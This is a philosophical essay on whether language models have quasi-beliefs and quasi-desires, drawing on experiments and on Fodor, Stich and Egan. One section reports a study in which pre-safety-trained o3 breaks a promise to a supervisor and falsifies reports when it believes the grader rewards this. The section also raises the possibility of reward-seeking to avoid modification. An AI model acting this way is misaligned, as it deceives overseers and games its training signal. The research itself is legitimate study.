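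A quasi-belief can explain the systemd file in the same way. Electrical activity in some processors produced the file. If the model had phrased its reply differently or run on other chips, different activity would have produced a slightly different file. It would still have been a file for systemd, as long as the assistant quasi-believed that it was writing for Linux and quasi-desired to supply working code. An engineer who traced every current but didn't know about the quasi-belief and quasi-desire would miss how little the result depended on the electrical details.

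The comparison with temperature makes quasi-beliefs seem more explanatory than they are. Physics explains why hot water contains fast molecules, and anyone with a thermometer can measure the temperature before the flask cracks. A quasi-belief ensures suitable behaviour largely because of how Chalmers defines it. This objection isn't fatal, since Jackson and Pettit allow dispositions such as fragility to program for their effects, but it limits what we learn. We learn that something in the system would reliably have produced a Linux file, but not what that something is. The vacuum cleaner that steers by an enormous table also has a quasi-belief about the sofa, which ensures only that some row of the table will send the machine around the sofa.

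### Changing a quasi-belief

James Woodward's interventionist theory, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), makes Davidson's demand testable. Woodward holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if the factor it cites had been different. One variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second, provided the intervention affects the second only through the first. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. The variables must also be distinct. Nobody can test whether being a bachelor causes a man to be unmarried, because changing one already changes the other.

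The circularity charge applies to this last requirement. If the quasi-belief about Linux includes the disposition to write a systemd file, an experimenter who removes the quasi-belief has changed the outcome by definition. She can avoid this by defining the quasi-belief without the outcome. Let *Y* be whether the assistant writes a systemd file. Let *Q* be whether the assistant is interpretable as believing that it is writing for Linux, based only on the rest of its behaviour, such as its file paths and its answer to "Which operating system is this for?" Neither guarantees the other, so she can ask whether changing *Q* changes *Y*.

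The obvious way to change *Q* is to tell the assistant that the programmer has a Mac. Suppose the paths, the installation advice and the start-up file all change. The message caused these changes, but it may not have done so through *Q*. "Mac" often appears near "launchd" in the text that language models learn from, so the message could have changed the start-up file directly. It would then be a common cause of the new paths and the new file, just as a fall in air pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm.

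The experimenter can make this less likely by varying the message. The programmer could paste in an error that only a Mac produces, or complain about the Dock. The programmer could mention a sister who owns a Mac, which includes the word "Mac" but is no evidence about the programmer's own machine. If the error and the complaint change the whole set of behaviours while the remark about the sister changes none of them, the assistant is responding to what the messages are evidence for. Unrelated word associations would be an unattractive explanation of this pattern.

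Such tests can also separate the quasi-belief about the exam from the one about Linux. If the assistant still writes a systemd file after learning about the Mac, but stops once the programmer says the exam is over, the quasi-belief about the exam was enough to produce the file. To test whether the quasi-belief about Linux would also have been enough by itself, the experimenter has to cancel the exam and leave the operating system alone. If each would have been enough, removing only one changes nothing, and she has to remove both to see the behaviour change.

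None of this shows that the effect goes *through* the quasi-belief. If *Q* is only a pattern in behaviour, it is hard to see how anything could go through it. The assistant's earlier file paths can influence its later replies, because a language model takes the conversation so far as input, but a fresh assistant that had written nothing would also respond to the news about the Mac. The effect must therefore go through whatever inside the system sustains the pattern. If a single inner state sustains all of it, the message changes that state, which then changes both the paths and the start-up file. If separate machinery produces each of them, the assistant still has the quasi-belief, but *Q* has no more influence on the file than the barometer has on the weather.

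Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether changing part of such a pattern changes the rest. They took six beliefs about oneself from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. They trained ten language models on short reactions to the same everyday events, such as a late bus, written from one of these beliefs at a time. Only the reactions differed, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

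The researchers then examined behaviour they had not trained. Before training, the models picked the reply matching a given belief on 16.7% of questionnaire items about matters such as coping and memory, the rate expected by chance with six replies. After training on that belief, they picked it on 31% to 41% of items. Models trained on an incapable person's reactions were about three to six times as likely as those trained on a capable person's to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that they could answer correctly. Wu and colleagues had predicted this effect before testing for it.

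The result is more than a redescription of the training, because nobody trained these models to say "I don't know". General gloom or cheerfulness doesn't explain the questionnaire results either, because it would have given the trained belief a third of the choices with the right tone, and the belief received 46% to 52%. Training on "unlovable" was an exception, since it raised choices of "worthless" even more. The presentation of the training sentences mattered too. In one model, the sentences shifted untrained answers by 22 percentage points when the model learned them as its own replies, but by only 11 when it learned them as examples on a therapy worksheet.

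Still, training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, and could affect factual answers by a route unconnected with the rest of the pattern. For example, a model that acquires a habit of sounding unsure might also say "I don't know" more often. Wu and colleagues write about instilling beliefs, but their behavioural results are evidence for quasi-beliefs and for some connection between the trained and untrained parts of the pattern.

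Smolin and Wilder varied only the text in a model's context. They had the model reason several times about the same case, for instance how likely a player in the party game Werewolf was to be the werewolf. After each stretch of reasoning, they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning preceded them. Chance produced the differences in reasoning, so this is close to a randomised experiment. A model's probabilities also generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. But that reasoning was in the model's context both times, so the text may have influenced the probability and the decision separately.

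### Tectonic plates

Simon Goldstein thinks that attitudes can be real without any particular inner machinery, such as structured internal representations. In a comment on *What does it mean to have a mind?*, he compares them with tectonic plates. Plates exist if and only if the best theory of geology includes them, and it includes them if and only if they help to explain the geological data. On the approach he favours, beliefs and desires likewise exist if and only if the best account of behaviour needs them. Nobody calls plates merely "as-if" objects, and Goldstein sees no reason to treat beliefs differently.

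If the argument works, any language model whose behaviour is best explained by beliefs has beliefs, and the prefix "quasi-" is unnecessary. That conclusion is too strong for a quasi-interpretivist who wants to stay neutral about whether models have beliefs. The argument's crucial premise is interpretivism, the view that a belief exists if it is part of the best theory of behaviour. Representationalists will reject this premise because they think the best theory of behaviour might posit states that lack what belief requires.

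Goldstein's test is also stricter than Chalmers's. People say a car "doesn't want to start", but a mechanic's account of the starter motor explains more, so the desire has no place in the best theory of the car. Engineers might one day have an account of the coding assistant that makes talk of belief unnecessary. By Goldstein's test, the assistant would then have no beliefs about Linux, but it would keep its quasi-beliefs, since an observer could still interpret its behaviour in terms of beliefs.

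Plates are a convenient example because they easily meet Davidson's and Woodward's requirements. Geologists can say where a plate ends and how fast it moves, and a plate is distinct from the earthquakes it explains. Goldstein could use something less tangible, such as inflation, which belongs to good economic theories although nobody can point to it. But the circularity charge would then return, because one can ask whether inflation explains the rising price of bread or partly consists in it.

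Critics also disagree with Goldstein about whether anything exists that could have the attitudes. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss the person-like characters that language models simulate. According to illusionists such as Jonathan Birch, these characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. Birch argues this because several models may help simulate one character in a single conversation. Goldstein ascribes beliefs and desires to the individual conversation instead of the model. An illusionist must reject this, but can accept that the conversation displays quasi-beliefs.

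### Kinds of explanation

Kepler worked out that the planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why. Astronomers could use Kepler's laws to predict where Mars would be and to treat hundreds of separate sightings as points on one curve. Quasi-attitudes can explain in the same two ways, by prediction and by unification, wherever the pattern in behaviour is real and continues. An observer can use them without a theory of how the machine works and without deciding whether it has a mind.

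Quasi-attitudes can also support counterfactual explanations, at least once someone has tested them by changing what the system is told. The assistant wrote a systemd file, but would have written a launchd file if it had been told that the programmer used a Mac. This explanation also includes a causal claim, because the lack of that information affected which file the assistant wrote.

We can say that the quasi-belief itself caused the file only if we assume that the paths, the installation advice and the start-up file have a common cause inside the system. Chalmers's definition does not guarantee this, and experiments on behaviour can make it probable but cannot prove it. The assumption is weaker than representationalism, since the common cause need not represent Linux or anything else.

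## Do quasi-beliefs predict what language models do?

If a coding assistant's file paths, installation advice and start-up files have a common cause, an observer should be able to predict some of them from the others. Smolin and Wilder looked for such a pattern in nine language models. They asked each model many questions about one uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They then tried to predict some of its answers from the rest, using a single number that they interpret as the model's degree of belief.

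### Sixteen questions about one fact

The facts came from three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf. The model saw what one innocent player could see and judged whether a particular other player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether the average result would be higher in condition A or condition B.

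Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each domain and asked 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely the fact was, and the model answered one with a probability, one with a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard for deciding to the model, and twelve specified it. For instance, a prompt might tell the model to screen anyone whose probability of disease was at least 10%. Another made missing a case nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who maximises expected value should treat these three prompts alike and say yes whenever the probability is above 10%.

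For each case, the researchers posit a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. They link it to the decisions by the formula

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

Here *aⱼ* = 1 means the model answers yes to question *j*, and the logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The number *z* varies between patients, while *αⱼ* and *βⱼ* depend only on the question. A large *βⱼ* means the decision depends sharply on *z*. Together, *αⱼ* and *βⱼ* determine the threshold, the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely.

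Suppose the threshold for some question is 20%. If *βⱼ* is 3, the model screens a patient with *z* = 0.3 about 83% of the time and one with *z* = 0.1 about 8% of the time. If *βⱼ* is 1, the figures are 63% and 31%. The model's decisions still depend on *z* in the same direction, but they are much noisier.

The formula has to be this restrictive. Otherwise the decimal 0.1011 could stand for yes, no, yes, yes, and thirteen digits would record every decision without connecting them. An unrestricted formula would also fit a model that screened only patients with a middling *z*. Such a model might be predictable, but it would not be acting as if it believed that the patients with the highest *z* were the most likely to be ill. To keep *z* on the scale of probabilities, Smolin and Wilder also require the model's numerical probability reports to vary around *z* itself.

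They also assume that the 16 answers are independent of each other once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to capture everything about the patient that makes the answers vary together. When the researchers used two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowed a more flexible relation between *z* and the answers, their predictions hardly improved.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated *αⱼ* and *βⱼ* from some of the cases and tested the predictions on others. In each test case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse.

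They report two measures of success. Concordance is how often the predictions correctly order two cases that the model answered differently, such as a patient it screened and one it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. *R*² compares the predictions' squared errors with those from always predicting the average answer. It is 1 if there are no errors and 0 if the predictions are only as accurate as the average. Predictions that get the order right but exaggerate every difference can have high concordance and a poor *R*².

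For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and *R*² between about 0.6 and 0.9. Weak models scored much lower on both. They still tended to answer yes more often as *z* rose, but the relation was weak and noisy, whereas the strong models came close to answering yes above a threshold value of *z* and no below it.

An observer might achieve this by learning a model's habits with each type of question. The researchers therefore also predicted answers to types of question they had not used to fit the formula. For example, they might fit it to the probability thresholds and the costs of error, then predict the bets. For these predictions, they used the same *α* and *β* for all questions and put in the threshold each prompt implied. They also fitted the formula in two domains and tested it in the third. In the hardest test, both the domain and the type of question were new.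 For the strongest models, concordance stayed close to 1 and *R*² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

The weaker models failed partly because they acted at different thresholds when given equivalent prompts. They often needed a higher probability of disease to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction to screen. Smolin and Wilder note that one could interpret this as risk aversion, so, as with the umbrella, an observer can sometimes attribute the failure to either the belief or the desire. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. For those models, using the stated probability alone also gave the researchers more than 90% of the predictive success they got from using all the other answers.

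This is good evidence that capable models have quasi-beliefs about such facts. The predictions could easily have failed, and often did for the weaker models. And an observer who knew only that a model tends to recommend screening would have no basis for predicting how it would bet on a werewolf.

### A risk calculator could pass

However, a system could pass most of these tests without having anything people would ordinarily call a belief. Suppose a hospital has a program that estimates each patient's risk of kidney disease from factors such as age and blood pressure, then compares the estimate with a threshold the doctor enters. That estimate determines every answer the program gives about the patient, and Smolin and Wilder's method would recover it almost perfectly. The program would fail in Werewolf, but a programmer could add a calculator for each domain.

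Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, agrees that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He thinks that to have beliefs, it must also behave much as a rational agent with those beliefs would. But the calculator meets this condition too, because it acts exactly as someone with that estimate and threshold should.

Chalmers would presumably grant the calculator a quasi-belief about the patient, as he grants the Roomba quasi-beliefs, so this isn't a counterexample to his view. It does show how thin a quasi-belief could be. Sydney's belief about the beer also affects what she buys on the way home and what she tells a guest. Smolin and Wilder examined one yes-or-no fact at a time, and nearly all of their decision prompts told the model what to aim for. The prompts also asked the model to reason before answering, so it might have written down an estimate and compared it with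 the threshold, much as the calculator does. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models believe anything.

### What do models quasi-desire?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) investigates what models aim for when the prompt doesn't specify a goal. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question with the options swapped, in case it favoured one letter.

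They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. Write *m* for an outcome's average utility and *v* for its variance. The model should then choose *x* over *y* with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right).$$

The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

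When a language model has to answer a question with one token (a word or part of a word), it gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a standard economic model of choice uses the same conversion rule, so one can always interpret the scores as utilities. Since some set of utilities will always fit a single question, utilities are informative only if the same set fits many different questions.

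Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit language models' choices, and that the fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that the OpenAI model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

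Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. But someone who desires an outcome also tries to bring it about, and doesn't just choose it from a list. If a model quasi-desires that a certain policy be adopted, and quasi-believes that writing a better essay would help, it should write a better essay, other things being equal.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this prediction. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. For each piece, they told the model that if it won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the piece written for the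 high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could write better than they did. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort, the judges preferred the resulting piece 76.8% of the time. High-ranked outcomes didn't improve the writing even compared with offering no outcome, so it isn't enough for a defender of the utilities to reply that a person who would rather save dogs than cats might work equally hard for either. The writing got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, which suggests that the models didn't simply ignore the promise, as they might have if they didn't quasi-believe in the sponsor. But training had probably taught the models to avoid the harmful causes the researchers chose, which may explain why those causes affected the writing when high-ranked outcomes didn't.

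The fitted utilities therefore predict choices between outcomes much better than they predict effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which a model's preferences predicted its donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well it performed tasks. The effect of the plea for effort is easier to explain with a quasi-desire to do what the user asks.

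*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found a different limit, that a model's preferences depend partly on its task. Five models made the same kind of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of preference across 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the finer rankings often changed. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten lives to one into roughly four to one, or twenty-five to one. Quoting such a rate as a measure of the model's quasi-desires without mentioning the task would therefore be a mistake.

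### Separating two motives

Even a steady pattern of behaviour can fit two different quasi-desires. Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model might come to quasi-desire either what its developers intended or a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that the two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

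An observer can separate them by changing what the model quasi-believes about the grader. Telling the model in the prompt isn't reliable, because capable models may suspect a test, so the researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers describing what the grader rewards. They first tried this with harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a list comprehension.

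A model that has read that the grader favours comprehensions might write more of them to please the grader. Or it might infer that users like comprehensions too, and write more of them to please the users. The researchers saw models reason in this second way, which they call belief transfer. To rule it out, they trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader favours comprehensions and users favour loops, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, trying to please users can't explain the difference.

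The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tests the method on three models whose motives were known because the researchers had trained them to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame weak training more than the method, since the model had already leaned towards the grader before they trained it to please the user.

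They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could finish its task only by using that tool. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while others had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

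| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that mainly quasi-desired to please the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking more promises when the grader rewards honesty, because the leadership then wants the task finished. If the late version had quasi-desired only to finish the task, the documents should have made little difference. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

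These results test a quasi-desire better than a ranking of outcomes does, because the researchers changed a quasi-belief and the model's actions changed as we would expect if it had a particular quasi-desire. But Højmark and colleagues do not show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to make the model quasi-believe that approval no longer protects it from modification.

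### The objection from instability

Some philosophers think that language models are too inconsistent to be worth interpreting in terms of quasi-beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* describes a "robustness strategy" for arguing against crediting language models with minds, by showing that their humanlike behaviour fails to generalise as it should. The same objection would count against quasi-beliefs, because an observer can't interpret a model's replies if they form no pattern.

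A short prompt can change what a model appears to believe, even about itself. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then said it was Qwen and usually kept saying so when the researchers tried to get it to drop the role. When a prompt instead gave it an implausible role, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The effect also didn't last when the researchers told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen.

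The reversal is less damaging than it looks, because a prompt is part of a model's evidence. A person who woke up with no memories might also accept what a plausible stranger told her about her name. An observer can distinguish a role from a quasi-belief by asking the model to stop pretending. The model then gives up the role of the agent but keeps the quasi-belief that it is Qwen. The reversal would be more worrying if a change that gave the model no relevant evidence had the same effect.

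Such changes sometimes matter. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisits an experiment that asked models "Should I pull the lever?" in the trolley problem, where pulling it sacrifices one person to save several. This wording can trigger flattery or a refusal to give advice. Without this and other distracting features in the question, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer, to sacrifice the one, 99% to 100% of the time, and the other three models converged on it too. So GPT-4o had a very steady view that the original prompt made hard to detect.

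Models' actions can also conflict with their statements. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that says an event is 60% likely but rejects a bet on it at two to one. If the bet wins two points or loses one, it gains 0.8 points on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1), so the model seems to act against its own estimate. Zhou and Ackerman mention research in which models endorse a position on an ethical question and then choose actions that go against it.

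Chalmers replies that a model needn't be consistent everywhere. He writes that "a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get a grip", and accepts that models will lack quasi-beliefs in areas where they are too inconsistent. This is reasonable, since people's beliefs are also patchy. But if an observer could decide after each failed prediction that it lay outside the core, no evidence could count against quasi-beliefs. The observer therefore has to say where the core is before making predictions within it.

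Smolin and Wilder did this for degrees of belief about yes-or-no facts, and the strongest models passed even in domains they hadn't used to fit the formula. The core of quasi-desires seems smaller. It includes broad preferences between outcomes and, in late versions of o3 before safety training, a tendency to follow the grader. It doesn't yet include exact rates of exchange or a willingness to work harder for a favoured outcome.

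We also can't assume that more capable models will always be steadier. When Trhlik and colleagues asked models which countries have better vibes, cooler people and so on, changing the task altered the rankings of Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often and those of the small model Llama 3.1 8B least often. But rankings that depend on the task can still be predictable. All five models moved towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script, so an observer who knew this could predict the shift. Perhaps the more capable models were better at tailoring their answers to each audience, which would be evidence for a quasi-desire to do the assigned job and against a fixed preference for certain countries.

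### Model, persona or conversation?

Two conflicting replies are inconsistent only if they come from the same quasi-believer. Suppose Gemini says in one conversation that it is Qwen and in another that it is Gemini. An observer who ascribes both statements to the model will find a contradiction, but one who ascribes separate quasi-beliefs to each conversation will find only a disagreement, like one between two people.

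Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the quasi-agents we talk to are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not abstract models or hardware. Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires could also belong to a persona, such as a helpful assistant with a certain name and manner, which might appear in many conversations. Wilder asks whether a model is better understood as a platform that simulates several agents or as one agent with its own beliefs beneath the personas.

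Dividing the bearers of quasi-beliefs more finely removes contradictions but also reduces what an observer can predict. If every reply had its own quasi-believer, no quasi-believer would be inconsistent, but no reply would help predict the next. The choice of bearer also affects how to interpret Smolin and Wilder's main result. Each of their 16 prompts presented the case from the beginning, so the pattern they found holds across separate exchanges. If the bearer is a single conversation, they found 16 quasi-agents that largely agreed because they ran on the same model, rather than one quasi-agent that was consistent 16 times.

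Smolin and Wilder had a model reason several times about one case. Answers usually predicted each other better when they followed the same stretch of reasoning, so the particular conversation matters. But answers that followed one stretch also helped somewhat to predict answers that followed another, so there is a pattern at the level of the model as well.

The bearer of quasi-beliefs may not need to be the same for every purpose. A programmer who wants to know which start-up file the assistant will write next should look at the conversation, where someone may have mentioned a Mac. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know about tendencies that will recur in future conversations, such as the readiness of late versions of o3 to break a promise when they quasi-believe that the grader rewards it.

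## Can behaviour be explained if nothing inside the system has content?

Suppose a Roomba has charged by the window every night for a month. Its owner then moves the charger to the door. When the battery runs low, the Roomba drives to the window and stops at a bare wall. An observer can explain this by saying the Roomba quasi-desires to recharge and quasi-believes that the charger is by the window.

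The clause "that the charger is by the window" has content, since it describes the world as being a certain way, in this case falsely. The observer ascribes this content to the Roomba when she uses the clause to describe it, but Chalmers's definition leaves open whether any state inside the machine has that content.

This is easy to miss because "belief" can mean either what someone believes or her believing it. Hunter argues in *The Nature of Believing* that even in people, only what they believe can be true or false. If Sarah weighs 60 kg, we use an even number to describe her, but her weighing 60 kg isn't even. Similarly, someone who believes a falsehood is wrong, but on Hunter's view there is no false state inside her.

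The comparison with weight helps answer the objection that quasi-beliefs explain behaviour only by relying on content that the system isn't said to have. The observer does use content when she infers from "the charger is by the window" that the Roomba will go there if it is seeking power. She couldn't infer this from a label like "state 17". But an engineer also uses the number 60 to work out whether a chair will hold Sarah, and there is no number inside Sarah. The calculation works because she has a mass, and masses stand in the same ratios as the numbers we assign to them. Something about the Roomba must likewise make the observer's clause useful for predicting its movements. That something might not have content itself, but the observer hasn't said what it is.

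### Fodor's inner causes

Jerry Fodor thought an explanation of behaviour had to appeal to inner states with content. His book *Psychosemantics* (1987) defends everyday explanations by belief and desire. *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991) quotes the conditions he thought a science must meet to vindicate those explanations. It must posit states that are "semantically evaluable", meaning that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. These states must have causal powers, and the rough generalisations of folk psychology must be largely true of them.

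This view is attractive mainly because it explains why the causes and effects of beliefs fit their contents. Someone who believes that the charger is by the window or the door, and then learns that it isn't by the window, will usually come to believe that it is by the door. The new belief follows logically from the other two, and they also cause it. Fodor explained this match by comparing the mind to a computer. A computer responds only to the form of its symbols, but a programmer can choose rules that lead from true sentences only to other true ones. If beliefs are inner sentences, their form can determine their effects, and rules like these can make those effects fit what the sentences mean.

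Representationalists can also explain why an action succeeds or fails by whether the representation guiding it is true. The Roomba reached its charger last week because its map showed the charger in the right place, and it failed today because the map was wrong. Segal observes in *Intentionality* that a thought's relation to real objects seems important to how it explains action.

Fodor thought that ascribing a belief to a system explains nothing unless the system has an inner state with content. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, reports his analogy with water. People once called many different liquids "water", until chemists found that H₂O was what quenched thirst. Pure H₂O became the core case and the other liquids derivative ones. Fodor thought that inner states with content are likewise what makes explanations by belief work. He therefore denied that planets believe Kepler's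 laws, because no state representing those laws makes a planet move. He would presumably have said the same about the vacuum cleaner that steers by an enormous table.

Fodor was surely right about the planets, but the analogy with water supports his general claim only if inner content is what makes the successful explanations succeed, which is the point in dispute. A state can have content and cause behaviour without causing it *because of* its content. A shout of "Careful!", for example, may start an avalanche because it is loud, not because of what it means. Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, calls it a dogma of the philosophy of mind that attitudes have their causal powers because of what they mean. Fodor's own computer model makes the worry pressing, because its machinery responds only to form.

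### Stich's syntactic theory

Imagine two identical Roombas in two identical flats, each with a map that is about the charger in its own flat. If someone swapped the machines overnight, each would drive exactly as the other would have. The maps are about different chargers, but this doesn't affect how the Roombas move.

Stephen Stich used a similar case against content in psychology. It comes from Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a distant planet where everyone on Earth has an exact physical duplicate. When Stich says "Eisenhower played golf", his duplicate makes the same sounds about a different statesman, so their beliefs have different truth conditions. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, sets out the argument he drew from this:

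1. A psychological explanation should cite only properties that a person shares with any exact physical duplicate.
2. People do not always share the contents of their beliefs with their duplicates.
3. So psychological explanations should not cite the contents of beliefs.

The first premise is open to doubt. According to a footnote in Jones and colleagues, Stich no longer found it obvious and wasn't sure it was true.

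In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich proposed a syntactic theory of mind that would explain behaviour without appealing to content. The theorist supposes that each subject has inner states that help to cause behaviour, and that these states can be paired with abstract formulas like those of logic. She then states her laws in terms of the formulas' structure. For example, states paired with "P or Q" and "not P" cause a state paired with "Q". This law holds whatever P and Q mean, and would hold even if they meant nothing.

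A brain state has a certain syntax because of its causal relations, not because a formula is written anywhere in the brain. What Stich calls skinny syntax counts only the state's relations to other inner states. He prefers fat syntax, which also counts relations to stimuli and behaviour.

A syntactic theorist would explain the Roomba's trip to the window like this. Contact with the charger a month ago put the machine into a state, *W*. Nothing has since replaced *W*, and *W* combined with a low battery causes a drive to the window. The machine then fails to recharge because nothing there supplies current. This explanation covers both the drive and the failure without mentioning misrepresentation.

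Fodor accepted for the sake of argument that ordinary content differs between duplicates, and proposed "narrow" content instead. A state's narrow content is a function that takes a context and gives the ordinary content the state would have there. The two Roombas' states have the same narrow content, because each would be about the other's charger if the machines swapped places.

Stich objects that narrow content groups together states that work very differently. Suppose a trusted friend tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room. Both believe it, and their beliefs have the same narrow content and the same ordinary content. But many sights and sounds would have produced this belief in Stich and not in Keller. A psychologist who classifies the two states together, rather than separating them as fat syntax does, can't state the laws about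 how each arises.

The example also counts against Stich. If he and Keller are both afraid of cats, both will leave the room, and we would like one explanation for both departures. But their beliefs differ in fat syntax, so a theorist who classifies states only by fat syntax will find two unrelated causes. Similarly, a second Roomba might have learned the charger's position from a phone app instead of by bumping into it. Both machines would go to the window today and fail for what looks like the same reason. Egan (1989) argues that content-based theories readily explain a large class of behavioural regularities that syntactic theories seem unable to.

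In a related reply, Fodor argued that Stich had overlooked the difference between the laws of psychology, which mention content, and the mechanisms that sustain them, which are computational. A quasi-interpretivist can agree with Fodor about using content to state the regularities, while leaving open what sustains them.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan also thinks that computation, not content, explains behaviour, but she keeps content as an aid to understanding. In *How to think about mental content* (2013) she discusses Shadmehr and Wise's theory of how people reach for objects. In this theory, the brain works out the positions of the hand and the target, then subtracts the first from the second to get the movement it needs. A sailor who knows the distance and bearing of the ship and of a buried treasure from home port can find the course to the treasure by the same subtraction. One mathematical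 description therefore applies to both reaching and navigation.

It could apply to the Roomba too. Measure positions in metres east and north from a corner of the room, and suppose that the machine is at (1, 1) and has stored (4, 5) for the charger. It computes

$$(4,5)-(1,1)=(3,4),$$

and drives five metres in that direction. The owner has moved the charger to (4, 1), so the Roomba should have gone three metres due east. Its arithmetic was perfect. It failed because the subtraction leads to the charger only in a home where chargers stay put.

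Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, includes such facts about the environment in what she calls the theory proper, along with the mathematical function that the device computes, the algorithm, and the structures and processes that carry out the algorithm. She holds that these are enough to explain success and occasional failure. A theorist who adds that a structure represents the charger, or the edge of an object, is giving an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics to the ability that people wanted to understand.

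David Marr's theory of vision posits a structure called EDGE. Marr could have called it "internal structure #17" without changing the theory. The name is useful because, in normal conditions, the structure occurs when there is an edge in the scene, and detecting edges helps an animal see what is where. In poor light, a shadow may produce EDGE, and we then say that the visual system has misrepresented the shadow as an edge. But the system is computing the same function it always computes, in conditions where doing so doesn't help the animal see.

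Egan imagines a visual device and its exact duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently. The same inner states correlate with edges on Earth and with shadows on the other planet, and in both places they help an organism to see. An author selling one textbook on both planets could say that the states represent "edgedows", a made-up category covering edges and shadows. The book sells badly, because readers on Earth wanted to know how they see edges. She concludes that theorists choose which content to assign partly to suit their audience.

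Error is therefore relative to a task. If the Roomba's task is to recharge, its map misrepresents the charger's position. But if its task is to return to where it last charged, the same computation has brought it to the right place, and there is no error to explain.

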